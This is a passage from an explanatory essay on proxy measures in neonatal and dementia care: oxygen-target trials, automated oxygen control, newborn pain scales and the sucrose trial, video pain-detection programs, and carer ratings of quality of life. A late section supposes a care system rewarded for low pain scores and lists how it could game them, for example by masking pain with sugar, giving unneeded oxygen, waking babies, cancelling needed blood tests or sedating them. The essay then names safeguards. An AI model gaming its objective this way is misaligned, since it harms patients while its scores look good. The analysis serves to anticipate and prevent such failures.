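The usual answer is a composite outcome, which counts a baby once if any of several bad things happens, but this gives those outcomes equal weight. The main outcome in SUPPORT, death or severe retinopathy, occurred in 28.3% of babies in the lower range and 32.1% in the higher, a difference that chance could explain. Per 100 babies, the lower range had 3.7 more deaths and roughly 7.5 fewer survivors with severe retinopathy. A controller that minimised this composite would choose the lower range, unless its designer counted a death as at least twice as bad as a case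 of retinopathy. Most parents would surely set the ratio much higher. The pooled analysis used a different composite, death or major disability by about two years of age, which was slightly more common in the lower range (53.5%) than in the higher (51.6%).

### A faulty oximeter

Partway through BOOST II, British investigators noticed that their oximeters displayed too few values between 87% and 90%. A calibration fault made the oximeters read one or two points too high when the true value was between 87% and 96%. The manufacturer supplied corrected software, and the British and Australian trials used it for all later babies. *Oxygen Saturation and Outcomes in Preterm Infants* (BOOST II Collaborative Groups, 2013) reports that, with the original software, 15.6% of babies in the lower range and 17.3% in the higher range died before discharge. With the corrected software, 23.1% in the lower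 range and 15.9% in the higher range died.

After the correction, babies in the lower group spent more time in their intended range, and more of them died. Time spent below 85% did not increase, so very low readings do not explain the deaths. This suggests that a controller that reliably keeps babies in a bad range could be worse than a nurse who often fails to keep them there. However, the babies studied before and after the correction were different, and investigators from the five trials have disagreed about whether the software explains the difference in deaths. The British and Australian trials also stopped early because of the deaths, which tends to exaggerate an effect.

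The Canadian Oxygen Trial (COT), which enrolled 1,201 babies in 25 hospitals across six countries (Medical Xpress, 2013), found no significant effect on death or disability. Its investigators concluded that an oxygen saturation target from 85% to 95% might be prudent, with strict alarm limits. They also found nothing in their results to justify advising against targets in the upper 80s (RT Magazine). Askie and colleagues concede that the pooled increase in deaths would not be statistically significant if corrected for the number of outcomes they tested, but still regard it as the best available guide.

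Guidelines have mostly based their oxygen targets on the trials' findings about deaths. Almudares and colleagues report a suggested range of 90–95% from the American Academy of Pediatrics and 90–94% in European guidelines. The best range remains unknown and may change as a baby grows. The trials also don't show that even higher targets would be safer. In two earlier trials with older premature babies, targets of 95–98% and 96–99% led to a longer need for oxygen or worse lung disease, without better growth.

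### What automation does to the reading

Automated control usually keeps babies' oxygen levels in the target range for longer than manual control does. In a crossover trial, 34 premature babies each spent 24 hours under manual control and 24 hours with automatic control added. With automatic control, the median time in range rose from 61.4% to 71.2%, and the number of manual adjustments fell from 77 to 52. *Closed-Loop Automated Oxygen Control in Preterm Infants Receiving Non-Invasive Respiratory Support* (Kaltsogianni, Dassios and Greenough, 2025) reviews 16 studies and finds the same pattern across several algorithms, with gains of more than 20 percentage points in some. Adults seem to benefit similarly. HealthDay (2026) reports a trial in which hospital patients on automated oxygen spent 85% of their time in range, compared with 63% under manual control.

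Time in range counts a minute above the range the same as a minute below it, so it can improve even when the more harmful error becomes more common. In one trial of 20 very small babies that Kaltsogianni and colleagues review, automation raised time in range from 33% to 58% and halved the time with oxygen saturation above 95%. But time below 85% rose from 11% to 14%. Judged by time in range alone, this would be a large improvement, even though low saturation may be more dangerous than high.

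The gains may also shrink with longer use. Most of the studies lasted a day or less. One study followed 25 extremely premature babies under automatic control for seven weeks and compared them with similar babies under manual control. Among babies receiving extra oxygen, automation increased time in the target range by nearly ten percentage points in each of the first two weeks, but the difference over the whole seven weeks was not significant. In another trial, babies under automatic control spent more time below the range during the first days of life, and this excess gradually declined.

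### The FiO2-C trial

Until recently, there was little evidence on how automation affects the babies' health. Kaltsogianni and colleagues mention a trial of 69 ventilated babies in which automation reduced chronic lung disease. *Future perspectives of heart rate and oxygenation monitoring* describes another study, which compared babies treated before and after one unit introduced automation and found no significant difference in their development at two years.

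The largest test so far is the FiO2-C trial, which Franz, Maiwald and colleagues (2026) report in *Automatic versus manual control of oxygen and neonatal clinical outcomes*. They enrolled 1,082 babies born between 23 and 27 completed weeks of pregnancy, in 32 intensive care units in China, Germany, the Netherlands and the UK. All the babies received routine manual control, and half also received automatic control, preferably until the equivalent of 32 weeks of pregnancy. Staff and parents knew which group a baby was in, but the specialists who examined the babies' eyes did not.

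The main outcome was a composite of death, necrotising enterocolitis, chronic lung disease or severe retinopathy. It occurred in 206 of 534 babies (39%) with automatic control and 222 of 538 (41%) with manual control alone. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.90 (97.5% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.24), where 1 would mean no difference.

| Outcome | Automatic control added | Manual control alone |
|---|---|---|
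| Death | 48 of 536 (9%) | 50 of 541 (9%) |
| Necrotising enterocolitis | 27 of 538 (5%) | 36 of 542 (7%) |
| Chronic lung disease | 104 of 486 (21%) | 110 of 485 (23%) |
| Severe retinopathy | 86 of 491 (18%) | 95 of 496 (19%) |

All four rates were slightly lower with automation, but differences this small could easily arise by chance. The groups had similar numbers of serious adverse events, 197 with automation and 192 without. Franz and colleagues report four serious software incidents, none of which apparently harmed a baby, and advise testing the algorithms before routine use. None of the outcomes in the table measures pain, which staff score separately.

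Chronic lung disease is hard to interpret as an outcome in any oxygen trial, because doctors diagnose it partly by whether the baby still needs oxygen at 36 weeks. In BOOST II, more babies in the higher range were on oxygen at that age, probably in part because they needed it to reach their target. When the British investigators tested whether babies could maintain 90% saturation with less help, the difference was no longer significant. FiO2-C used a similar test for babies on low levels of oxygen, so its diagnoses depended less on how readily each unit gave oxygen.

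### Why better control may not have helped

The trial was too small to rule out a worthwhile benefit. Its planners wanted 2,340 babies, but recruitment was slow and the trial stopped at 46% of that number. If 41% of babies do badly under manual control, the confidence interval for automation runs from about 31% to 47%. Askie and colleagues needed about 5,000 babies to detect a difference of four percentage points in their own composite. The favourable result from the 69-baby trial is even weaker evidence, since small trials often produce large differences by chance.

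Automation may also have changed the babies' oxygen too little to matter. Moving the whole target range by six percentage points changed the pooled death rate by 2.8 points. Keeping a baby in the same range for an extra tenth of the day is probably a smaller change, though it could matter more if it prevented the longest drops in saturation. Nurses also adjusted the oxygen in both groups of FiO2-C. If they were already preventing the most harmful episodes, the controller had mainly brief and mild ones left to correct, and units with fewer nurses might gain more from it.

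A wrong target range would also produce this disappointing result. No trial has established the best range for each week of a baby's life, and the algorithm keeps saturation within whatever range clinicians enter. Oximeter errors have a similar effect because they shift the true saturation at which the controller holds the baby. Zhou and colleagues report that oximeters tend to overestimate saturation in people with darker skin. A controller using these readings could keep babies with darker skin short of oxygen for weeks, even though their recorded time in range was excellent. A blood test could reveal the error, which more precise control would leave undetected.

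Saturation may also be too indirect a measure of how much oxygen reaches the organs that doctors want to protect. Viaroli and colleagues point out that the oxygen reaching the brain also depends on blood flow and on how much haemoglobin the blood contains. Kaltsogianni and colleagues describe two small crossover trials, with 15 and 12 babies, that also measured oxygen in body tissue (brain tissue in the first trial). Automation increased time in range by seven percentage points in the first trial and nine in the second, but neither trial found a significant effect on tissue oxygen.

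The trial certainly lacked statistical power. The other explanations are plausible but harder to separate, and several could be true at once. None of the explanations involves the controller gaming its objective. The controller could adjust only one input and could not raise its score by neglecting the baby's feeding or warmth, which may be why the trial found no evidence of harm.

### Steering by oxygen in the brain

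If arterial oxygen saturation is too remote a measure, one taken nearer the brain might work better. A brain oximeter shines near-infrared light into the baby's head to estimate the oxygen saturation of the tissue there. In an early trial that Viaroli and colleagues describe, giving doctors this reading and a treatment guideline reduced the babies' burden of abnormally high and low brain oxygen by 58%. Long-term outcomes did not differ, but the trial was too small to establish whether the approach affects them.

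Hansen, Pellicer and colleagues tested the same approach on a much larger scale in *Cerebral Oximetry Monitoring in Extremely Preterm Infants* (2023). Their trial, SafeBoosC III, enrolled 1,601 babies at 70 sites in 17 countries. For the first 72 hours after birth, half received treatment guided by brain oximetry and half received usual care. Death or severe brain injury occurred in 35.2% of the oximetry group and 34.0% of the usual-care group. The relative risk was 1.03 (95% confidence interval 0.90 to 1.18), so a large benefit is unlikely.

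The follow-up, *Cerebral Oximetry in Extremely Preterm Infants* (2026), found much the same at two years. In the brain oximetry group, 47.1% of children had died or had a moderate or severe disability, compared with 48.0% under usual care. Average scores on a test of cognitive development were 92.8 and 93.2.

SafeBoosC III tested doctors' decisions, and only for three days, so it does not directly show what an automatic controller would achieve. But it weakens the idea that a reading taken closer to the injured organ is enough. Abnormal brain oxygen may partly reflect how ill a baby is, in which case correcting the reading would leave much of the illness untreated.

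Arterial oxygen saturation affects outcomes, since changing its target probably changed how many babies died, but this does not mean that every extra hour in range helps. Researchers can use an intermediate measure such as time in range to check within a day whether a controller works as its designers intended. They still have to count deaths, illness and disability in a randomised trial to find out whether it improves babies' lives.

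### Workload and hidden deterioration

Automation has a clearer benefit for the staff. In the 34-baby crossover trial, it reduced manual adjustments by about a third. Franz and colleagues conclude that long-term use to reduce caregivers' workload might be considered safe. The resulting division of labour resembles the one Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend, with the easily measured task in one job and the rest in another. The controller manages the saturation, and the nurse has more time for feeding, comfort and the parents. The babies benefit from this only if the hospital does not then assign each nurse more babies.

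A more serious worry is that automatic correction may mask a baby's deterioration. Suppose a baby develops a lung infection. Under manual control, saturation falls, an alarm sounds and a nurse comes. An automatic controller instead raises the oxygen concentration from 30% to 45%, and saturation stays at 93%. Anyone who watches only the saturation will think the baby is well until the controller can no longer compensate.

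In FiO2-C, the number of deaths, the babies' ages at death and the main causes were similar in both groups, so masking probably did not cause many deaths in those units. It could be more dangerous where staff check on babies less often. The oxygen fraction still rises as the lungs get worse, so a unit could set an alarm for a sustained increase in it, in addition to the usual saturation alarms.

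## Newborn pain scores and the sugar trial

No test can check a baby's pain score the way a blood test can reveal that an oximeter reads too high. Hospitals still use these scores because sick newborns go through several painful procedures a day, most commonly the heel lance, a prick in the heel to draw blood. Until the mid-1980s, surgeons often operated on babies without any pain relief, partly because many doctors believed that a newborn's immature nervous system could not feel pain. *Assessing Neonatal Pain with NIPS and COMFORT-B* (2022) credits a study of premature babies with changing this view. The study found that babies who received too little pain relief during surgery had a stronger stress response and a less stable recovery.

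### From a grimace to a number

*Assessment and Management of Pain in Preterm Infants* (2022) identifies the Premature Infant Pain Profile, or PIPP, as the scale researchers use most often. According to Medical Algorithms' *Premature Infant Pain Profile (PIPP)*, an observer watches the baby for 15 seconds before the procedure, notes the heart rate and oxygen saturation, and watches again for 30 seconds afterwards. Five items record the reaction: changes in heart rate and saturation, bulging of the brow, squeezing of the eyes and deepening of the creases between nose and mouth. Two more record the baby's gestational age and whether it was asleep or awake beforehand. Each item is worth 0 to 3 points, for a maximum of 21. According to *Acute Pain Management*, a total of 6 or less is usually read as minimal pain and more than 12 as moderate to severe pain.

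The items for age and sleep presumably compensate for the weaker reactions of very immature or sleeping babies. On the chart in Santé Tropicale's *Echelle PIPP*, a baby of less than 28 weeks' gestation gets 3 points for its age, and a quietly sleeping baby gets 3 for its state. Suppose two babies each get 2 points on each of the five reaction items. A full-term baby who was awake and active scores 10, while a quietly sleeping baby of 27 weeks' gestation scores 16, which is in the top category. The designers of the scale had to decide how much pain a muted reaction hides, and they couldn't check the six-point allowance against babies' own reports of pain.

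More than 40 scales for newborn pain exist. Some of the variety is useful. A scale for needle pricks measures a sudden reaction, which a baby in pain for days after an operation may not show, and a baby on a ventilator cannot cry aloud. *Pain assessment scales in newborns* (2014) concluded that the choice depends on the baby's age, the type of pain and the setting. But several scales cover the same babies and procedures, and newborns cannot report their own pain to show which scale is most accurate. Llerena, Tran and colleagues (2023), in *Neonatal pain assessment*, add that observers may mistake stress for pain. According to Baxter, van der Vaart and colleagues (2025), in *Is noxious stimulus-evoked electroencephalography response a reliable, valid, and interpretable outcome measure*, the US Food and Drug Administration accepts a few of the scales in drug trials only because nothing better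 is available.

The choice of pain scale may affect which treatment looks better. *Impact of skin-to-skin contact on acute procedural pain in newborns* (2025) pooled nine trials that compared holding a baby against a parent's bare skin with giving it a sweet solution. Overall, the two treatments did equally well. Only one trial found a significant advantage for the sweet solution, and it was the only one to use a scale called N-PASS, but it may have differed from the others in other ways.

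### The sugar trial

Sucrose, or table sugar, is a standard treatment for newborns' pain during minor procedures. A nurse puts a little sugar water on the baby's tongue about two minutes beforehand, and the baby usually cries and grimaces less. In 2010 Rebeccah Slater and colleagues published a trial testing whether sucrose also reduces the response of the brain and spinal cord. They studied 59 newborns at University College Hospital in London who needed a heel lance, and randomly assigned each baby to receive 0.5 ml of either 24% sucrose or sterile water. The researchers, clinicians and parents did not know which babies had received sucrose.

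The team recorded the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG) and isolated the part of the response specific to the painful stimulus. They also measured the spinal reflex that pulls the leg away and scored each baby on PIPP. The main analysis included 44 babies, 20 given sucrose and 24 given water.

| Measure | Sucrose | Water |
|---|---|---|
| Pain-specific brain activity, mean (95% confidence interval) | 0.10 (0.04 to 0.16) | 0.08 (0.04 to 0.12) |
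| PIPP score, mean (95% confidence interval) | 5.8 (3.7 to 7.8) | 8.5 (7.3 to 9.8) |
| Babies whose facial expression did not change | 7 of 20 | 0 of 24 |

The difference in PIPP scores was statistically significant, but the differences in brain activity and in the size and timing of the leg reflex were not. Slater and colleagues concluded that sucrose might not be an effective painkiller and that doctors should not take the lower scores as evidence of pain relief.

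The trial was small, which weakens its finding of no difference. Brain activity was 0.02 higher with sucrose, and the figures in the table imply a confidence interval of about −0.05 to 0.09. The lower end would mean that sucrose cut the response by more than half. Cobo, Hartley and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying noxious-evoked baseline sensitivity in neonates to optimise analgesic trials*, later estimated that a trial with a similar EEG measure needs 66 babies in each group to detect a 40% reduction reliably. Adjusting for each baby's response to a mild test stimulus would lower that to 16, but the 2010 trial did not use this method. The trial therefore doesn't establish whether sucrose dulls the brain's response.

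### Less pain, less distress or less expression

Sucrose may help the baby even if it doesn't change the recorded brain response. Pain has a sensory part (how strong it is) and an emotional part (how unpleasant it is). *Trial of Repeated Analgesia with Kangaroo Mother Care (TRAKC Trial)* links the sensory part to the somatosensory cortex, where Slater's team found continued activity, and the emotional part to regions further forward. The paper suggests that sucrose probably changes the emotional part. Gursul, Hartley and Slater (2019), in *Nociception and the neonatal brain*, similarly think sucrose probably reduces distress without altering how the nervous system processes the injury. They warn that it may therefore not protect babies from the long-term effects of early pain.

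Other brain studies have produced mixed results. Gursul and colleagues describe an EEG study in which sucrose weakened a response over the right frontal area, which would be consistent with sucrose making pain less unpleasant. Two studies using near-infrared light found that sugar solutions calmed babies' behaviour without reducing the brain's response to pain, while another found that glucose weakened or blocked that response. Gursul and colleagues put more trust in the 2010 trial because it compared the lance with a control stimulus and analysed only the pain-specific part of the response. Their argument is fair, though Slater, who led the trial, is one of the colleagues.

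Sucrose may also suppress the signs of pain without relieving the pain. A drug that paralyses the muscles would do this by preventing grimaces, and a baby occupied with a sweet taste might also move its face less. This cannot be the whole explanation, since some studies found that sucrose also slowed the heart rate. The sugar could also be a pleasure that partly makes up for the pain, as a treat after an injection cheers a child whose arm still hurts.

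How much these explanations matter depends on the view of welfare. If welfare consists of feelings, a less distressed baby is better off, regardless of activity in the somatosensory cortex. If the aim is to protect the developing brain, reducing distress may help little. The drop in pain score from 8.5 to 5.8 is the same under either view, and would be the same if sucrose only hid the pain.

### Testing the brain signal itself

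EEG readings seem more objective than facial expressions, and some evidence supports trusting them more. Gursul and colleagues report that the EEG response grows with the strength of the stimulus, does not appear after sounds, lights or ordinary touch, and shrinks when a local anaesthetic numbs the skin. In adults, brain activity during painful procedures correlates strongly with what people report. But the measure covers one spot on the scalp for a moment after a sudden injury, so it cannot track pain that lasts for hours. In *The Lancet*, which published the 2010 trial, critics objected to the small area and short recording. Cobo and colleagues acknowledge that adults' brains can respond in much the same way to painful and painless stimuli, although they found the infant signal to be more specific.

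In their protocol, Baxter and colleagues plan to test the measure by gathering raw recordings from many research centres and analysing them all in the same way, looking for a wave that peaks about 560 milliseconds after the skin breaks. For reliability, they will check whether raters agree on which recordings are good enough to keep. For validity, they will test whether the wave is larger after a real heel lance than after a sham one, and larger without an anaesthetic than with one. Independent data are very important because only one research centre was using this exact method when the protocol was written.

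A good result would show that the wave tracks how much of the injury's signal reaches the brain. It would leave open whether the wave tracks how unpleasant the experience is, because both comparisons vary the sensory intensity. The dispute over sucrose could therefore continue even if the EEG measure passed every test in the protocol. Baxter and colleagues also say that they cannot determine the smallest change that would matter to a baby, because there is no standard method for doing so.

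*Electroencephalography during acute painful procedures in neonates* (Gunawan, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports the first stage of that project. It covers 55 studies, 35 from the UK, and still describes the validity of brain measures as not well established. Only three studies tested sucrose. The median study recorded 41 babies, mostly born near term, so there is least evidence on the very premature babies who undergo the most procedures. Half of the 44 studies with usable details did not make clear how many babies' data were lost to poor recordings.

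A larger trial can also fail to confirm an EEG result. In an early study, gently brushing a baby's leg before a heel lance reduced the brain response by 40%. *Effect of parental touch on relieving acute procedural pain in neonates* (2024) then tested stroking by parents in 112 newborns. The difference in brain response was −0.11 (confidence interval −0.42 to 0.20), so the trial did not confirm a benefit.

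### More trials on the same scales

Most research on sucrose has continued to rely on pain scores. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, covered 74 studies with 7,049 babies in *Sucrose for analgesia (pain relief) in newborn infants undergoing painful procedures* (2016) and concluded that sucrose is effective for single heel lances and injections. The review's successor, *Sucrose for analgesia (pain relief) in newborn infants undergoing heel lance* (2023), covers 55 trials with 6,273 babies and finds that sucrose probably lowers PIPP scores by 1.74 points after 30 seconds and 2.14 after a minute. In 2026, Cochrane's *Does giving newborns sugar water during needle procedures reduce their pain?* drew a similar conclusion about needles in veins from 29 studies with 2,764 babies.

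In the summaries for parents and clinicians, these results become the claim that sucrose "probably reduces pain". The trials support that claim only if a lower score means less pain, which Slater's team questioned. Including thousands more babies makes the estimate of the score more precise but doesn't test this assumption. *The effectiveness of repeated sucrose for procedural pain in neonates* (2023) takes the assumption further. The researchers inferred that sucrose was working because average scores on the revised PIPP stayed between 5.7 and 6.8. But all 172 premature babies in the study received sucrose, so there was no comparison group, and the scores might have been low anyway.

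Lord, Harding and colleagues (2026), in *Pain Management During Neonatal Blood Sampling*, report that sugar lowered pain scores at 30 seconds by 1.88 points in premature babies but by only 0.87 in full-term babies, where the confidence interval just includes zero. They also list 20 of the 55 heel-lance trials as being at high risk of bias because people may have known which treatment a baby had received. Observers who expect sugar to help may rate a baby's grimace as milder.

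None of this shows that nurses should stop giving sucrose, since its known immediate side effects are minor and a baby who cries less may well be suffering less. But someone who sets an objective for a machine needs stronger evidence that a lower score means less suffering, because the machine may act on the score thousands of times.

### Programs that read pain from video

Guidelines recommend scoring a newborn's pain every four to six hours and after painful procedures. A camera could monitor the newborn continuously between those checks. Acikgoz, Yigit and Celik (2026), in *Evaluation of Pain in Infants of the First 100 Days of Age*, built a phone application for this purpose using N-PASS, the Neonatal Pain, Agitation and Sedation Scale. They filmed 1,000 newborns in a Turkish hospital for a minute each, and three researchers scored a three-to-five-second segment of each recording. The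 researchers agreed closely, with kappa values of 0.91 to 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

The team then used one researcher's scores as the correct answers for training. They trained the program on images and sounds of 800 babies and tuned it on another 100. On the last 100, it was right about whether a baby was in pain 82% of the time. With so few test babies, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from the low 70s to the high 80s. The paper does not report how many of the 18 errors were missed pain and how many were false alarms, which matters for a device meant to call a nurse.

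The program's answer counted as right if it matched that of the researcher using the scale. If N-PASS rates a motionless baby in pain as comfortable, the program is counted as right for making the same mistake. The three researchers' close agreement does not rule out such errors, since all three applied the same rules to the same film. The babies were also full-term, no more than five days old and free of serious illness, unlike many patients in intensive care.

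Earlier systems have the same limitation. Kasundra, Chanchlani and colleagues (2025), in *Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Assessment of Postoperative Pain*, review two that combine several kinds of data on newborns. Their accuracies were 79% and 82%, and their areas under the curve were 0.87 and 0.91. The area under the curve is the chance that the program rates a randomly chosen recording labelled "pain" higher than one labelled "no pain". Both systems learned from human scores on N-PASS and a similar scale, and both used the same 45 babies, only nine of whom were assessed for pain after surgery.

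Older children can rate their own pain, which allows a stricter check of facial analysis. The results that Kasundra and colleagues collect are mixed. A program that analysed the faces of 45 children aged 7 to 18 had areas under the curve of 0.84 to 0.94 against a numerical pain rating. In a study of 83 children aged 8 to 18, facial analysis agreed only weakly (agreement index 0.36) with the Wong-Baker scale, on which a child picks the drawing that matches the pain. Nobody knows which result better indicates how well facial analysis works in newborns.

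Researchers can avoid pain scales by labelling recordings according to whether a painful procedure had just taken place. *Machine learning classification of EEG responses to pain-related vs non-pain-related stimulus* (2025) does this for premature babies, comparing a second of EEG just after a heel lance with a second of ordinary activity. The label is certain because researchers know whether the lance happened. But it records only the stimulus, so a baby whose anaesthetic worked perfectly would still get the label for pain.

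### How far agreement with the scale can carry

Some arithmetic shows how little a program's agreement with a scale may reveal about its agreement with pain. Suppose that the program's readings correlate 0.9 with the scale and the scale correlates 0.6 with pain. The second figure is invented, since nobody can measure it. Put all three quantities in standard units, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and split the program's reading and the pain into a part that follows the scale and a remainder:

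program = 0.9 × scale + √(1 − 0.9²) × u

pain = 0.6 × scale + √(1 − 0.6²) × v

The remainders u and v are also in standard units, and neither correlates with the scale. Multiplying the two lines and taking the average gives

correlation of program with pain = 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.436 × 0.8 × c = 0.54 + 0.35c,

where c is the correlation between u and v. It can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, so the program's correlation with pain can lie anywhere between 0.19 and 0.89.

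The value of c depends on why the program and the scale disagree. If human raters make random errors, a program trained on hundreds of recordings may average them out and follow pain better than any single rating does, in which case c is positive. If the program gives low readings to babies whose breathing tubes partly hide their faces, and those babies are in more pain than the scale indicates, c is negative.

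| Program's correlation with the scale | Possible correlation with pain, if the scale's is 0.6 |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | −0.28 to 1.00 |
| 0.80 | 0.00 to 0.96 |
| 0.90 | 0.19 to 0.89 |
| 0.95 | 0.32 to 0.82 |
| 1.00 | 0.60 exactly |

As a program imitates the pain scale more closely, the range of its possible validity narrows and the top of that range falls. A program that copied the scale perfectly would be exactly as valid as the scale. To be more valid, it has to disagree with the scale where the scale is wrong, and developers who test it only against the scale will count each of those disagreements as an error.

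### What a system rewarded for low scores could learn

The applications described above assess pain but do not act on it. Suppose a hospital connected one to a system that schedules procedures, chooses comfort measures and adjusts oxygen, and rewarded that system for low PIPP scores. The system would soon learn to give sucrose. In the 2010 trial, sugar lowered the average score from 8.5 to just under the cutoff for minimal pain, so a system that sought stronger relief only above that cutoff would usually stop at sugar. If sugar changes babies' facial expressions without reducing their pain, this would be a case of causal Goodhart. Repeated doses are also risky, because Cochrane's 2016 review found that their long-term effects on development were unknown.

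The system could also lower the score by exploiting the scoring rules. PIPP counts the drop in oxygen saturation during the procedure, so the system could give the baby extra oxygen just before the lance. This could take up to three points off the score, but the baby would receive oxygen it did not need. PIPP also counts the rise in heart rate from a baseline. A baby already upset by a nappy change starts with a faster heart rate, which leaves less room for a rise, so the system could time the lance to follow an upset. And because a quietly sleeping baby gets three extra points, the system could lower the score by waking the baby first.

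The system's behavior would depend heavily on how the hospital combined the pain scores. Lord and colleagues cite a study in which babies at risk of low blood sugar had a median of nine blood tests. A system scored on the day's total could lower that total by cancelling tests, including ones that would have caught a dangerous fall in blood sugar. If the hospital used the average per procedure instead, the system would gain nothing by sparing a baby a needless test and could improve its average by adding nearly painless ones.

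Drugs are the most complete way to quiet a baby. N-PASS has a separate part for sedation, but Acikgoz and colleagues used only the part for pain, and none of the babies they filmed had received painkillers or sedatives in the previous day. Their program's data therefore included no sedated babies, and it might well rate one as comfortable. Quieting a baby with drugs can also be dangerous. Gursul and colleagues describe a trial of oral morphine in premature babies that stopped early because of serious breathing problems. The trial found no reduction in pain scores or brain responses, but it had enrolled too few babies by then to show whether morphine worked.

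A hospital could block most of these routes by keeping oxygen, sedatives and the choice of blood tests out of the system's control. It could also cap the number of sucrose doses and require a minimum level of measures with broader support. Skin-to-skin contact is a good candidate when a parent is present. Lord and colleagues report that it lowers pain scores by about 3.5 points compared with a control, and in a study that Gursul and colleagues describe, premature babies in their mothers' arms also had a smaller brain response to a needle. Staff could record EEG from a sample of babies as a held-out measure. If pain scores fell but the brain response did not, staff would know to check what the system had changed, but they would still have to judge whether the babies were more comfortable or only quieter.

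## Reading distress and quality of life in people with dementia

Dementia is a lasting and usually progressive loss of memory, language, judgement or other mental abilities that makes everyday life harder to manage. Unlike newborns, people with dementia were once able to describe their pain, and many still can. The designer of a care system can read outward signs, as with a baby, but can also ask the person, ask someone who knows them, or look up what they wanted before the illness. These sources often disagree, and some of the disagreements grow as the illness advances.

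### Who can still answer

There is evidence that people with mild to moderate dementia can rate their own quality of life reliably. In *Self-reported quality of life in progressive cognitive decline*, Kinchin (2025) criticises health economists for often turning to relatives as soon as a person is diagnosed. What a person can report depends partly on the type of dementia. Alzheimer's disease damages memory, so questions about last month are harder than questions about now. Frontotemporal dementia impairs judgement, which makes it difficult to compare options. In Lewy body dementia, attention can change within hours, so someone who answers poorly after lunch might have answered well that morning. Kinchin suggests shorter sessions, timed for a person's better hours, and brief questions on a phone about how they feel at that moment.

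The EQ-5D is a health questionnaire with five questions, on mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety. When people with moderate to severe dementia answer it on separate occasions, their answers agree poorly, with an index below 0.6. In *Association between self-reported and proxy informant Health Quality of life*, Boucaud-Maitre, Jaballah and colleagues (2025) enrolled 332 residents of six Caribbean nursing homes but had both a self-rating and a staff rating for only 194. If a system aimed to raise the average self-rating in such a home, its objective would leave out residents who could not answer.

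### When a carer answers instead

The usual substitute is a rating by a relative or a member of staff, called an informant report. Depending on the questionnaire, informants give their own view of the person's quality of life or answer as they think the person would. *Understanding the influence of different proxy perspectives* (Engel, Sokolova and colleagues, 2024) pooled 96 studies that compared informants' ratings with people's own. The table gives the average gap in standard deviations. A positive number means people rated their own quality of life higher than the informant did.

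| Severity of dementia | Informant's own view | Answering as the person would |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.39 | −0.09 |
| Moderate | 0.74 | −0.13 |
| Severe | 1.28 | 0.53 |
| All results | 0.53 | 0.25 |

The figures by severity in the right-hand column come from only six results, and the figure of 1.28 comes from four. Engel and colleagues describe one study that used both instructions with the same families. People with dementia rated their own quality of life at 34.7 on average. Their carers rated it at 29.5 when giving their own view and 32.1 when answering as the person would, so rewording the instruction halved the gap. Rewording does not always help that much. *Examining interrater agreement between self-report and proxy-report responses* (2024) studied 63 residents in aged care and found that they rated their lives significantly higher than relatives did under either instruction.

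Carers may rate a person's quality of life lower than the person does for several reasons. Relatives tend to compare the person with how they were before the illness, while people with dementia compare themselves with their peers. Staff compare a resident with other residents, and some seem to judge the quality of the care they give. A carer who is depressed or worn out may give lower ratings. Carers agree with the person more closely about things they can see, such as walking, than about mood.

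If carers only marked everyone down by the same amount, a designer could add it back. Suppose they ranked people exactly as the people ranked themselves, but 0.53 standard deviations lower. A constant gap of d between two raters adds d²/2 to the variance, so the intraclass correlation, an index on which 1 means complete agreement, would be

1 / (1 + 0.53²/2) = 0.88.

Engel and colleagues found a pooled value of 0.30 across the six studies that reported one. Most of the disagreement is therefore about which people are doing well, so a fixed correction would not remove it.

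Boucaud-Maitre and colleagues' results suggest that staff may instead be rating how independent residents are. Staff ratings had a correlation of 0.82 with residents' ability to wash, dress and feed themselves, compared with 0.54 for residents' own ratings. A system trained on the staff ratings would learn an objective that mainly rewards independence. That objective fits the view that welfare is healthy functioning, but it could underrate the welfare of a resident who needs help with every meal and still enjoys the day. Fewer than half of the residents studied had a dementia diagnosis, so the figures may differ in a dementia unit.

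The self-ratings may still be wrong. Some people with dementia are unaware of how much they have lost, and some may not understand the question. Whether unawareness makes a rating wrong depends on one's view of welfare. If welfare consists of feelings, a woman who feels well and has forgotten that she is ill is doing well. The choice of rater can also affect which treatments are funded. Kinchin reports that NICE, the body that decides which treatments England's health service pays for, turned down the Alzheimer's drug lecanemab in 2024 while acknowledging that informant ratings may have understated patients' quality of life.

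Kinchin proposes collecting ratings from both the person with dementia and their carer while the person can still answer, so that carers learn where they misjudge. A system could use the same records to learn how one daughter's ratings relate to her mother's. But it would apply the correction later, when the mother can no longer answer, and the gap between carers' ratings and the person's own appears to widen as dementia gets worse.

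### Pain scales and a phone app

When people with dementia can't say whether they are in pain, staff rely on observation. On PAINAD (Pain Assessment in Advanced Dementia), an observer gives 0 to 2 points each for breathing, moans and cries, facial expression, body language and how hard the person is to console. A total of 2 or more out of 10 suggests pain. On the MOBID-2 scale, a carer who knows the person guides them through five movements and watches for signs of pain in the muscles and joints. The carer also considers signs from the past week of possible pain in the internal organs, head or skin, then rates the person's overall pain from 0 to 10. Researchers usually treat 3 or more as clinically relevant.

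PainChek is a phone and tablet app that automates part of this work. It scans the face for three seconds and looks for nine movements linked to pain, such as tightened eyelids or a wrinkled nose. The user then answers 33 yes-or-no questions about the person's voice, movement, behaviour, activity and body. Each sign adds one point, and the app classifies the total as no pain (0–6), mild (7–11), moderate (12–15) or severe pain (16–42). The artificial intelligence supplies at most 9 of the 42 points, so a person showing all nine facial signs would score only "mild" unless the carer recorded at least three other signs.

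*Evaluation of the psychometric properties of PainChek* (Sampson, Davies and Vickerstaff, 2025) tested the app on 63 hospital patients with dementia in London. Its scores correlated with PAINAD scores at 0.79 just after the patients moved, but at only 0.53 at rest. At rest, 86% of PainChek assessments fell in the "no pain" band, while PAINAD indicated pain in 40% of the patients. A system that gave painkillers whenever its scale indicated pain would treat far more people if it used PAINAD, and the study cannot show which scale is more accurate.

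The app may also respond to discomfort in general. At rest, its scores correlated about as strongly with a scale of symptoms such as breathlessness (−0.56, negative because high scores on that scale mean comfort) as with PAINAD. Two people using the app at once put a resting patient in the same band 78% of the time, but so many patients were in the lowest band that chance alone would have produced about 75% agreement. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.15. Sampson and colleagues prefer an index that is less affected by lopsided data, which was 0.76.

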